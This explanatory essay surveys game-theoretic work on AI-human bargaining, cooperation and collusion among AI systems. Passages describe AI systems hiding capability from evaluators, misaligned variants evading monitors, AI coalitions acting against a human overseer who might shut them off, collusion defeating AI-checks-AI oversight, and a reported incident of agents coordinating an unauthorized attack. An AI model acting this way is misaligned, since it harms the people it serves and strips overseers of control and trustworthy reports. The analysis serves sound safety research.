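Suppose an AI that doesn't care about humans depends on them heavily, with an independence of only 0.1, but needs them to hold just 5% of the resources. Suppose too that failing to reach an agreement would halve humans' payoff from 0.63, its level before AI, to about 0.32. Mohseni uses the Nash bargaining formula, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement, weighted by bargaining power. With equal bargaining power, humans get about 34% of the resources and a payoff of 0.82, well above their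 level before AI. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it offers them about 8%, and their payoff is 0.32.

In the second case, nobody fights, and neither side would do better by ending the trade. Total output may be far higher than before, but humans have still lost half of what they had, even though the AI would be nine-tenths less productive without them. Barnett is right that AI could greatly increase total wealth, but that doesn't determine how humans and the AI would divide it.

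Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In 62% of them, there was a deal that would benefit both sides even if the AI didn't care about humans, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These figures depend on the parameter ranges used, so they aren't estimates of how likely either outcome is.

### Refusing to produce

Humans might get better terms from a superintelligence by withholding their work. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that does not value human welfare and needs human-owned zinc to make paperclips. He then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

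As long as a government can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI steals less to keep that production. If it has no rivals, it can take whatever it likes, but it still has a reason to leave humans enough to keep producing, just as a sensible dictator taxes instead of plundering. Suppose it can either tax humans 60 tonnes every year or seize 100 tonnes this year and only 20 in each later year. The later amounts are smaller because people with nothing to gain produce little. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

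The hardest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. If humans produce a surplus, it steals all of it. But they can produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose buying zinc from humans is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 40. The AI pays in advance if waiting for delivery reduces the value of the purchase by no more than a fifth.

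Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail at once. He also warns against training AI systems to care only about the short term, because in his model the AI that plunders is a strong one that ignores the future. Some safety researchers recommend such training because it gives AI systems less reason to seek power.

Thompson's results are less reassuring than they look because the humans whom the AI taxes get nothing in return, and he accepts that the AI might become a rational slave-owner that feeds and educates people to keep them productive. Permanent rule of that kind could itself be an existential catastrophe. His argument for taxation and credit also assumes that the AI wants what humans make. He suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to reduce the harm it does them as a side effect, but they would need to have something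 it wanted.

A refusal to produce also works only if the whole population keeps to it, and Thompson treats the population as one player. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups of humans can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal, however much the AI needs the input. A supplier or coalition has leverage only if nobody can undercut it.

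That supplier may be a small minority. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before, without any care from the AI, until independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs an AI with an α of 0.81 to stay better off when independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from the assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the minority's advantages, the majority would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Still, the example shows how control of chips could protect the people who hold them and few others.

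### Whether leverage falls as capability grows

Once an AI no longer needs human labor, it loses nothing if humans refuse to work. Humans can then protect themselves only by being able to damage it. If resources become five times as productive, humans need a 20% share to be as well off as before, so they must be able to destroy more than 20% of the AI's potential output. Otherwise, an AI indifferent to human welfare would prefer a breakdown in cooperation to leaving them that much.

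Before full independence, the two kinds of leverage add up. An AI with an independence of 0.8 would refuse the deal that leaves humans 30%, because it can produce 80 units alone but would keep only 70 under the deal. If humans could also destroy 15 units in a conflict, the AI would expect only 65 without a deal and would accept. It would still have done better if humans had not existed, so Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as mutualism, and it looks more like deterrence.

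These thresholds are proved mathematically, but Mohseni only assumes that growing capability will carry AI past them, as its independence rises and the relative cost of conflict falls. He also assumes that more capable AI will have more bargaining power and be able to inflict greater losses on humans.

The assumption about independence is plausible for a system that exceeds people in nearly every domain. But to be independent, the AI would also need robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, and it might depend on people for years to build and power its data centres. Some economists also think automation may keep creating new tasks for humans, in which case the dependence might never end.

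The assumption about how much an AI would lose in a conflict depends on the kind of damage humans can do. If humans can destroy a fixed 30 units of output, an AI that can produce 100 units risks losing 30% of its output, but one that can produce 1,000 risks losing only 3%. If humans can instead cut the power to half of the AI's data centres, it risks losing about half its output however capable it becomes, at least until it finds a way to protect its power supply.

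Biology offers examples of lasting partnerships between very unequal species. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria for energy, and humans keep many domesticated animals. But these partnerships can weaken or end when the stronger partner finds a substitute. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to perform the one function it still needed from them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Mohseni adds that domesticated species do last, but the stronger partner controls their breeding, which is not what people who hope to trade with AI want.

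An AI that needed nothing from humans might leave them alone, as Barnett expects. Mohseni agrees that humans would then keep what they had before AI. In the model, δ is then zero, so humans lose nothing from a breakdown. But δ can be positive even without violence, because an AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials leaves them with less.

The law Hanson relies on has a similar problem. Rights to property and contract keep an AI peaceful only while it gains more from trade than from breaking the rules, or loses enough by breaking them. Once humans have lost their leverage, something else must enforce the law for it to bind an AI. Mohseni thinks the enforcer could be another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans. The only other option he sees is a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

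### How much the AI would have to care

When an AI no longer needs humans or fears them, only its concern for them can keep them above their baseline. Mohseni calculates how large this concern, α, must be. If a fully independent AI has a capability of 100 and humans need a fifth of the resources, leaving them that share reduces the AI's output by 20 units and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. To accept this, the AI must weigh each unit of human payoff more than 30 times as heavily as a unit of its own output, which requires an α of about 0.97.

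That is a minimum, however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power can choose the exact share, and it stops giving as soon as the next bit of resources is worth more to it than to humans, so it has to care slightly more than this minimum. The table shows both figures for several levels of capability, again assuming that resources are five times as productive when humans use them.

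| Capability, κ | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The requirement approaches 1 whatever units are used for the two payoffs. This conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI's capability grows, the value it places on an extra unit of resources must rise without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans who are just at their baseline. The arguments for instrumental convergence support part of this premise, but they don't show that the value of an extra unit must keep rising with capability.

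The result changes a great deal if the premise is false. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 1,000 while humans' resources also become a hundred times as productive. The required α for an AI with all the bargaining power stays at 0.84, because humans need a much smaller share to match their old position. But Mohseni notes that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point. Across parameter combinations where independence, bargaining power and the cost of conflict for humans were all high, the median required α was 0.98 when the value of the AI's output grew with capability and 0.51 when it did not. So developers who could make an AI's goals satiable would need far less precision about the rest of its values.

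A satiable AI would still need to care about humans to some degree if they valued their ability to correct it as well as their income. The better correction works, the more reason the AI has to resist it. Suppose control accounts for half of what humans value, and no increase in income could compensate for losing all of it. If the AI is fully achieving its goal and correction always works, its degree of care, α, must be at least two-thirds. If correction works one time in ten, one-sixth may be enough.

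Training may also teach an AI to care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as the approval ratings people give it. If people's actual payoff makes up only a tenth of what the AI cares about on their behalf, an AI with an apparent α of 0.9 bargains like one with an α of 0.47.

### Promises under shifting power

Humans who expect to lose their leverage could try to secure good terms first, but they would face a commitment problem. James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) used this problem to explain why states go to war when both would be better off with a settlement. A declining power cannot rely on a rising one to keep today's terms, so it may prefer to act while it still can, even if its rival has done nothing wrong. Salib and Goldstein give the Peloponnesian War and the First World War as arguable examples.

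Suppose humans now get 40 points from their relationship with AI. A more capable AI could give them 60 and still do better than it does today, but once it is independent it will have reason to give them only 10. If nothing can hold it to a promise of 60, humans do best to halt its development and keep their 40 points, even though both sides would have preferred the deal. Mohseni proves that a binding promise would prevent every halt of this kind.

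A moderately caring AI can make these halts more common. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the possible future situations when α is 0, 86% when it is 0.8, 43% when it is 0.99, and none when it is at least 0.998. An α of 0.8 improves the present arrangement for humans, which gives them more to lose, but it is too small to protect them once the AI is independent. This complicates the case for early success, because a first system that treats people well could give them more reason to stop its successors. Stopping them might be the safer choice, since the halts are wasteful only compared with a promise that the AI may be unable to make.

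Any device that makes the promise binding would have to keep working on an AI that may be able to find ways around it. The two sides would also have to agree on its terms, which will reflect their bargaining power at the time. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still halt the transition. If an AI could verifiably make promise-keeping one of its final goals, that would solve the problem, but this too is a form of alignment.

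Both sides of the debate draw on Fearon's work. Barnett cites it to show that different values don't make war inevitable, since rational parties fight only when bargaining breaks down. According to Mohseni's summary of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Simon Goldstein argues that two causes of breakdown, commitment problems and failures of information, are unusually likely between humans and AI. A comparison with states makes this plausible. A rising country usually takes years to build an army, and its neighbours can count much of it. An AI's abilities, however, may jump with a single round of training, and even its developers may be unsure what it can do.

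The AI may also have reason to keep humans unsure how capable it is. If humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system gains by looking weaker than it is. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 units to the system and evaluators detect 30% of attempts to hide ability, hiding gains it 7 units on average, so it will hide whenever the disadvantages of doing so amount to less than that. In Mohseni's model, both aligned and misaligned systems hide their ability, provided that highly capable systems are not too common, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt a system on capability alone.

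### Selection among AI variants

Even if developers built an AI that cared enough to leave resources to humans, it would not be the only AI. Developers copy, modify and retire their systems, and a variant that leaves resources to humans has less for its own growth. Dan Hendrycks has argued more generally that natural selection favours AI systems over humans, and Mohseni calculates what it would take to resist that selection pressure.

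Imagine that a variant's growth is proportional to what it has left after any sharing or penalty. Aligned variants give 20% to humans, so they have 80% left. A misaligned variant gives humans nothing, but monitors detect it half the time and then remove 60% of its resources, so it keeps 70% on average and dies out. If monitors detect only 30% of misaligned variants, these keep 82% on average and displace the aligned ones. Aligned variants are safe from displacement only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the share they leave to humans.

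When the monitors come from the same AI population, misaligned variants weaken the monitoring as they spread. With the figures above and an initial detection rate of one half, misaligned variants die out if they start as less than a third of the population and take over if they start as more.

AI systems that all care about humans to some degree face a social dilemma. Each benefits, by its own values, when another spends resources on human welfare, so each would prefer that the others do it. Mohseni proves that if even one system with its own resources cares less than the threshold for an AI acting alone, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that matches the pre-AI baseline. One very well-aligned superintelligence would therefore not be enough to keep humans above that level unless it or someone else restrained the rest.

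These results assume that the variants that keep the most resources spread the fastest. Developers and customers could change which variants spread by choosing which systems to copy and pay for. Mohseni counts these choices as sanctions, and they can favour aligned variants only while people can tell which variants are aligned.

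## Cooperation among AI systems and whom it serves

A superintelligence that no longer needed people might still need other AI systems, or at least have to take them into account. If several of these systems could make and keep agreements, they might avoid fighting each other, restrain a dangerous new system, or divide up what humans now own.

Selfish agents do not keep agreements by default. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma. The models consistently defected when a game lasted only one round. Agents can do better if they expect to meet again, can read each other's code, or can bind themselves by contract. Very capable AI systems would probably be better than people at all of these.

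### Repeated play

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who respond to any defection by defecting forever have reason to cooperate when the chance of another round, *q*, is at least 0.5. The same threshold applies if the game is certain to continue and *q* is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. AI systems that deal with each other thousands of times a day could easily meet this condition.

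The threshold rises if a defector might escape punishment. Suppose defecting has some chance of disabling the other player, after which the defector collects 5 points in every later round. If that chance is 25%, cooperation requires a *q* of at least 0.67. If it is 50%, cooperation fails however likely another round is. Repetition can therefore help sustain cooperation between AI systems of similar strength, but it does little to restrain one that could win outright.

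Under permanent punishment, a single mistake also ends cooperation for good. If there is a 1% chance in each round that a player misreads cooperation as defection, cooperation has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. More forgiving strategies can recover from an error, but they deter defection less.

Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation language models achieved through repeated play fell sharply when their partners varied. A new partner has no reason to punish an agent for cheating someone else unless it knows the agent's record. But a list of past moves can mislead, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that defected to punish a cheat from the cheat itself. A good reputation system may also have to show whom each agent was playing and how that partner had behaved before.

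Even when repetition produces cooperation, the arrangement can be very unfair. The folk theorem in game theory holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. The bank robbers Tanya and Cinque can each secure 1 point a round by always defecting. Suppose that Tanya defects in odd rounds while Cinque cooperates, that both cooperate in even rounds, and that if either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. If they keep to the pattern, Tanya averages 4 points a round and Cinque 1.5.

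Cinque gets a bad deal, but he would get only 1 point a round by refusing it, so he does best to accept when *q* is above about 0.84. At a *q* of 0.9, fair cooperation, permanent defection and this arrangement are all equilibria. Greater intelligence might help the players find all three, but it doesn't determine which one they should choose.

### Reading each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that agents can cooperate even in a single round if they can read each other's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the setup, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose Tanya and Cinque both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player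 gets 3 points. If Cinque submits anything else, Tanya's program defects and he gets at most 1 point. The same is true for Tanya, so neither gains by changing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

Cooperation that depends on exact matching is very fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a C++ program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a Python program that follows the same rule. A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of large neural networks, such as today's leading AI systems.

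Another solution is for the programs to simulate each other. Suppose each program cooperates outright 10% of the time and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every program before it copies that move. A program that always defects averages 1.4 points against such a program, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

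With three players, each simulation would start 1.8 more on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which the programs use to coordinate how far back to simulate. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without this shared stream, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's programs can.

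Some of those equilibria are not worth reaching. Tennenholtz proved another folk theorem, which shows that programs can enforce very unequal outcomes. For example, Tanya and Cinque could submit programs that check whether both contain the agreed code. If so, Cinque's program always cooperates and Tanya's cooperates 40% of the time. Otherwise, they defect. Tanya averages 4.2 points and Cinque 1.2, yet Cinque can't do better by submitting a different program.

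In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

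They then had agents running on the language model Kimi K2 write programs that read each other's code, and let the agents revise the programs between rounds. Some agents had instructions to deceive when it helped, and their programs included feints, but these agents did not score much higher than their opponents. This suggests that visible code gives some protection against deception, at least when both sides use the same model.

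However, the agents could read the programs but not the model that wrote them. A powerful AI would have to prove that the code it displays controls its actions and that it won't replace the code later. Other AI systems might be able to check this in cases where humans can't, and humans have no source code to offer in return. AI systems could therefore reach agreements that humans could not join. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also see an advantage for humans, because auditors can inspect and test a written program far more easily than a neural network.

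### Contracts that agents negotiate

A contract makes cooperation worthwhile by changing the payoffs. Suppose Tanya and Cinque agree that anyone who defects must give the other 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields 3 instead of 0. Each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms for cooperation: repetition, reputation, contracts, and mediation, in which players can let a trusted third party choose their moves. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models. The researchers also simulated populations in which higher-scoring models became more common. This selection increased cooperation under the four mechanisms, so the results did not depend on the models being kind.

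In that study the researchers supplied the general form of the mechanisms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied how agents work out terms in a richer game. Two copies of the same language model cross a board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces the promise. Across six models, agents broke an average of 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba.

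The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before playing. The agents discussed which squares each would pay for, another model turned their agreement into code, and the game enforced it. The average joint score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

Contracts left in ordinary language did worse on those boards than no contract at all, with both players finishing only 46% of the time. The agents agreed to cover about as many squares as in the coded contracts, but they then tended to treat the contract as sufficient and turned down further trades they needed to finish.

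On boards where only one player needed help, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. When the contracts transferred points instead of paying for squares, only one player was due any points from the other on 39% of these boards. The form of a contract can therefore affect both the size of the gains and how agents share them.

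These results come from a simple two-player game that enforced contracts perfectly, and most models played each board only once under each type of contract. Outside a game, AI systems of similar strength could perhaps enforce contracts on each other, even where a human court could not.

### Who is inside the agreement

Repetition, open code and contracts help the parties to an agreement, but the agreement may harm other people. Suppose Tanya and Cinque are now rival shopkeepers who cooperate by keeping prices high. Each earns 3 points instead of 1, and their customers lose 6 in total. The shopkeepers gain 4 points between them, so overall everyone is 2 points worse off.

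Dafoe and colleagues recognise this problem but propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall. They give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and if most people become better at it, these direct gains will often exceed the harm to outsiders. Second, skills that also help with coercion tend to cancel out when everyone acquires them, much as two chess players who both improve will still win about as often as before. Third, in both biology and history, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or warring ones, as when single cells formed organisms and tribes grew into cities and states.

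They offer this as a hypothesis and have substantial reservations about it. Criminals cooperate through hidden markets and reputation systems, and companies can work together to take wealth from society without producing more. Understanding another agent helps in making it a fair offer but also in finding its weaknesses. An agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats as well. One also cannot simply remove coercion, because punishment often sustains cooperation and rivalry between groups has been one of the main reasons people learned to cooperate.

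The condition that the gains be widely shared matters most for superintelligence. If AI systems learn to cooperate much better with each other while humans improve only a little, the chess argument fails because only one player has improved much. The historical argument is weaker still, because a large structure can succeed at the expense of those it absorbs or displaces. The hypothesis is more plausible if everyone has access to a capable AI that serves their interests, since people would then in effect share the AI systems' skills. But this assumes that the systems are aligned with the people they represent.

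Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that cooperating AI systems could jointly restrain a misaligned one. Suppose, for example, that stopping a dangerous system takes resources worth 10 points, and that each of five other systems would gain 4 points if it were stopped. None of them would act alone, because it would lose more than it gained. If they split the effort equally, each gives up 2 points and gains 4, so all of them have reason to take part. This example assumes that the five systems together are strong enough to stop the dangerous one, which may not be true.

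The calculation is the same if the five systems want to stop a human overseer who might switch them off. Better cooperation makes the coalition easier to form, but the members' aims determine whom it acts against. In a table of research problems, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave cooperative AI their highest rating for importance and neglect, but their lowest for tractability.

### Collusion

Collusion is cooperation among AI systems that harms the people they are meant to serve. AI systems can collude without malice or shared final goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if two AI systems can each achieve more by working together at humans' expense, it is rational for them to do so.

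Pricing algorithms may already provide a mild example. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law arguing that firms may be more likely to collude if they use AI to set prices, even if they never communicate. This could happen through repeated play. An algorithm that cuts its price wins customers at first, but if its rival's algorithm responds with a cut of its own, both earn less afterwards. Each may learn by trial and error to keep its price high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that this could happen without developers intending it, since the systems might learn on their own that collusion is profitable.

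Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) mentions apparent collusion between fairly simple algorithms that set fuel prices. But prices can be high for other reasons, and algorithms that collude without an agreement leave no message or contract for investigators to find. If these algorithms did collude, then collusion does not require anything close to superintelligence, though greater ability may make it more effective. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that more capable models collaborated more successfully in malicious scenarios. It sets no threshold for unacceptable risk, because the risk also depends on the people and institutions around the models.

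Collusion would also undermine some plans for making AI safe, such as using one model to check another's work. The check is worthless if the two cooperate to hide a problem. Even so, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found no papers on the safety of interacting AI systems in the company research it reviewed.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He accepts that collusion could occur, but argues that some arrangements would make it impractical and that nobody has given a good argument that it is inevitable in all of them. He would use many systems with different training, information and roles. Some would propose answers, and others would look for faults in them. Developers would limit communication between the systems and keep each one fixed from one problem to the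 next, so that it couldn't remember how the others had behaved.

Such a design would remove much of what agents need to cooperate. A system without memory can't reward or punish past behaviour, and one that knows little about the others can't read their code or make contracts with them. Collusion would also fail if even one critic exposed it. If each of ten critics has a 20% chance of reporting a deceptive answer and they act independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will report it. But if all ten are copies that respond in the same way, the chance is still 20%, so adding critics helps only if they respond differently.

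The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, thinks it is hubris for humans to expect to stop twenty systems far smarter than they are from cooperating with each other if all twenty would do better by it. The systems might not need memory or a way to communicate. Each could reason about the kinds of system it is likely to be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. Humans could not join such an agreement because they cannot predict the systems' behaviour well enough.

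Giving AI systems conflicting goals would not necessarily stop them from cooperating against humans. If two systems each have the goal of controlling the whole universe, both do better by getting rid of humans and tossing a coin for the universe than by letting humans switch them both off. The coin toss gives each a 50% chance of success, while being switched off gives it none. To rule out every such deal, developers would have to give the systems exactly opposite goals, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do this with systems as poorly understood as neural networks. The partnership might break down once one side could overpower the other, but by then it could be too late for humans.

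Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AI systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but asks how people could use them to protect the world from stronger systems a few months later. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could help design and build defences in advance. The dispute is therefore partly about how much safety people can get from systems that are not yet strong enough to collude.

Game-theoretic results on programs that can read each other's code give each side some support. Copies of one model have an easy basis for cooperation because each can predict the other's reasoning from its own. No theorem guarantees cooperation between different systems that cannot inspect each other, and the known methods have problems even when the code is open. Drexler therefore has the stronger case when the systems really are diverse and isolated. But developers usually run many copies of the same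 model because it is cheaper, so they would have to create these conditions deliberately and check that they hold.

A recent incident shows how hard it can be to isolate AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days in July 2026. About 1,200 agents shared a channel even though each ran in a separate environment, according to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026).

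All these agents came from a single developer, so the incident is not a fair test of the diverse systems Drexler recommends. But it counts against any plan that assumes separation is secure just because it was designed to be. It also shows that large numbers of agents don't need to be superintelligent to coordinate against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

### Making AI systems readier to compromise

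Some people worry more that AI systems will cooperate with each other too little. In 2025 the blogger Peter McCluskey described a scenario in which a leading AI is mostly aligned with humans but has rivals close behind it. It attacks first to keep the next powerful AI from threatening its goals, and most people die in the conflict. McCluskey proposed that developers make AI systems more willing to compromise with each other, so that none has reason to attack first.

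Suppose the leading AI has a 60% chance of winning everything if it attacks now, and expects to end up with 30% of the world's resources if it waits without an agreement. If it values resources by the square root of its share, attacking is worth 0.60 to it and waiting is worth 0.55, so it attacks. If it can rely on its rival to accept an equal split, the split is worth 0.71, so it doesn't attack. An AI that values resources linearly would still attack, because half of the resources would be worth only 0.50 to it. McCluskey's proposal depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would be uncertain of victory and averse to risk.

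His suggested methods would take fairly few resources. Developers could add training examples in which AI systems merge their goals or settle disputes in a kind of parliament. They could also train systems together in games that reward cooperation, and make them more averse to conflict. He also suggests including fewer stories in which an AI assumes that the next AI will be hostile, since a model trained on such stories might come to act the same way.

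McCluskey doesn't claim that this would greatly reduce the danger. He gives less than a 5% chance that a leading AI will want to attempt this kind of conquest within ten years, and he thinks a larger risk is that AI systems will gradually take power from humans through subtle deception. If readiness to compromise made that gradual takeover easier, the proposal could do more harm than good. For example, it might lower the risk of war from 5% to 4% but raise the risk of gradual disempowerment from 20% to 22%.

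He would like AI systems to refuse to cooperate when one is checking another for deception and to cooperate in almost all other cases. But he expects a disposition that depends on the situation to be harder to train than one that doesn't. A general readiness to trust other AI systems could also make a joint attack on humans more attractive. In an earlier example, two systems that attacked together had a 70% chance of seizing all resources and would split them equally, so each expected 35%, compared with the 30% that humans had offered. If each thought there was a one-in-five chance that its partner would take its half, it would expect only 28% and would accept the humans' offer. Training that removed this distrust would lead both systems to prefer attacking.

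Critics of the proposal replied that peace between AI systems helps humans only if the systems have a reason to include humans in the deal. Copies of an AI may learn to coordinate anyway, because they depend on the same hardware and expensive training. But if they no longer need human workers and can take human property for less than it would cost to buy, nothing in their agreement requires them to leave people anything, and getting them to do so would still mean solving the alignment problem.

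How much the systems would have to care about humans depends on how much they give up to include them. Suppose two AI systems can either split all resources equally or take 45% each and leave humans 10%. They value resources linearly, and the human payoff is 1 with the 10% and 0 without it. Including humans means each system gives up 5% of the resources, so it prefers to do so if α, the weight it gives to the human payoff, is above about 0.05. McCluskey's mostly aligned AI would easily meet this condition, and for such systems his proposal could prevent a war that nobody wanted. Two systems with an α of 0 would also avoid the war, but they would leave humans with nothing.

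## Whether systems grow more cooperative as they grow more capable

Larger models and better training have greatly improved AI systems' reasoning and coding, and many people hope cooperation will improve in the same way. Trivedi and colleagues argue that it won't as long as developers train and test AI against a world that doesn't respond to it. They call this approach solipsistic and conclude that even a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative.

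Because they treat cooperation as a property of a whole society, their argument could hold even for a system that means well.

### Training against a world that does not respond

Developers train a language model on a fixed body of text, adjust it using a fixed reward model (a program that scores its answers), and measure the result on fixed tests. Trivedi and colleagues find three assumptions in this method: that the system's actions don't change the world, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents can be predicted without accounting for how they will respond to the system.

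People change their behaviour in response to a system once it is in use. Pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose some of their flying skill, so the autopilot is then paired with a less able pilot. Institutions change too, as when universities rewrote their honour codes after plagiarism detectors appeared. Other algorithms also adapt, often within days. If many automated devices on a power grid react to the same price signal, they can all switch on and then off together, which makes demand less stable.

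Trivedi and colleagues imagine a case that combines these effects. Three rival reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system did what its developers asked.

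Exploiting a pattern in past data can also destroy the pattern. Suppose a company's purchasing AI has learned from old records that suppliers of a $100 part give in when a buyer demands a discount. Judging by those records, demanding more will save more. But the suppliers notice and raise their opening price. The table is based on the assumption that a discount of *d* dollars leads them to add *d*²/20 dollars.

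| Discount | Saving predicted from old records | Rise in opening price | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $10 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |

Up to $10, a bigger discount improves both the AI's score on the old records and its actual saving. Beyond that, every change that improves the score lowers the saving. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining. They prove that it happens when other parties respond strongly enough to the system and their responses hurt it.

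Much depends on how strongly others respond. If the suppliers added only *d*²/100 dollars, a $20 discount would still save $16. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke stronger responses, because deeper exploitation gives others more reason to adapt. This is plausible if others can adapt, but suppliers with no other customer might have to accept whatever a superintelligence offered. An AI that notices its savings shrinking also has a selfish reason to demand less.

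A more lasting danger is that everyone's responses settle into a bad equilibrium. If a new system shifts two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from steady cooperation to permanent defection, their joint total falls from 6 points a round to 2, and neither can restore cooperation alone. Trivedi and colleagues measure the risk of releasing a system by this kind of loss, and point out that even a perfectly aligned system could cause one. Laws and customs take months or years to change, so an AI that adapts in days may do the damage before anyone can correct it.

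### Why prediction does not replace participation

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how everyone will adapt and plan accordingly. No past data describe a world in which the new system is already operating. People may also change their behaviour if they know a system is predicting it. The possible combinations of responses multiply quickly too, reaching 10²⁰ if 20 parties can each respond in 10 ways. Designers usually cope by treating the other parties as fixed, which repeats the original mistake of ignoring how they adapt.

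A forecast can still come true after people react to it. Suppose forecasts of high turnout make people less likely to vote, so that actual turnout is 80% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 40% then produces a turnout of 60%, and a forecast of 60% produces a turnout of 50%, but a forecast of 53.3% produces a turnout of 53.3%.

The harder problem arises when any of several forecasts would come true if people believed it. If Tanya and Cinque both trust a forecast that they will cooperate in the repeated game, they may well cooperate. A forecast that they will defect would be just as accurate if they trusted it, so a forecaster whom everyone trusts is choosing the outcome for them.

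Trivedi and colleagues object to such a choice even if the prediction behind it is perfect. In an open society, people affected by an important decision can contribute what they know, challenge the decision and demand reasons for it. They also disagree about values, and any single objective favours some values over others. The system may also change what people want, and so end up satisfying preferences it helped to create. When people see an arrangement as illegitimate, they resist it or leave, and it stops working.

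This gives people a good reason to object to rule by a superior predictor, but less reason to expect such rule to fail, because a superintelligence might be strong enough to stop them from resisting or leaving.

### Replies to critics

Some critics would prefer one well-aligned system to a group of interacting ones, which might collude, deadlock or race each other into taking risks. Trivedi and colleagues accept that groups can fail in these ways. They reply that a single system will still have to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms after its release, even if its developers designed it without considering them. If its alignment is subtly wrong, there is also no other system to catch the error.

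Others point out that developers already train models to be helpful, honest and willing to defer. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this training rewards behaviour that matches a fixed set of human judgements, and that a sufficiently capable model may learn to appear cooperative only while it is being evaluated. They acknowledge research on training several agents together, but say it is still a minor part of how leading models are made.

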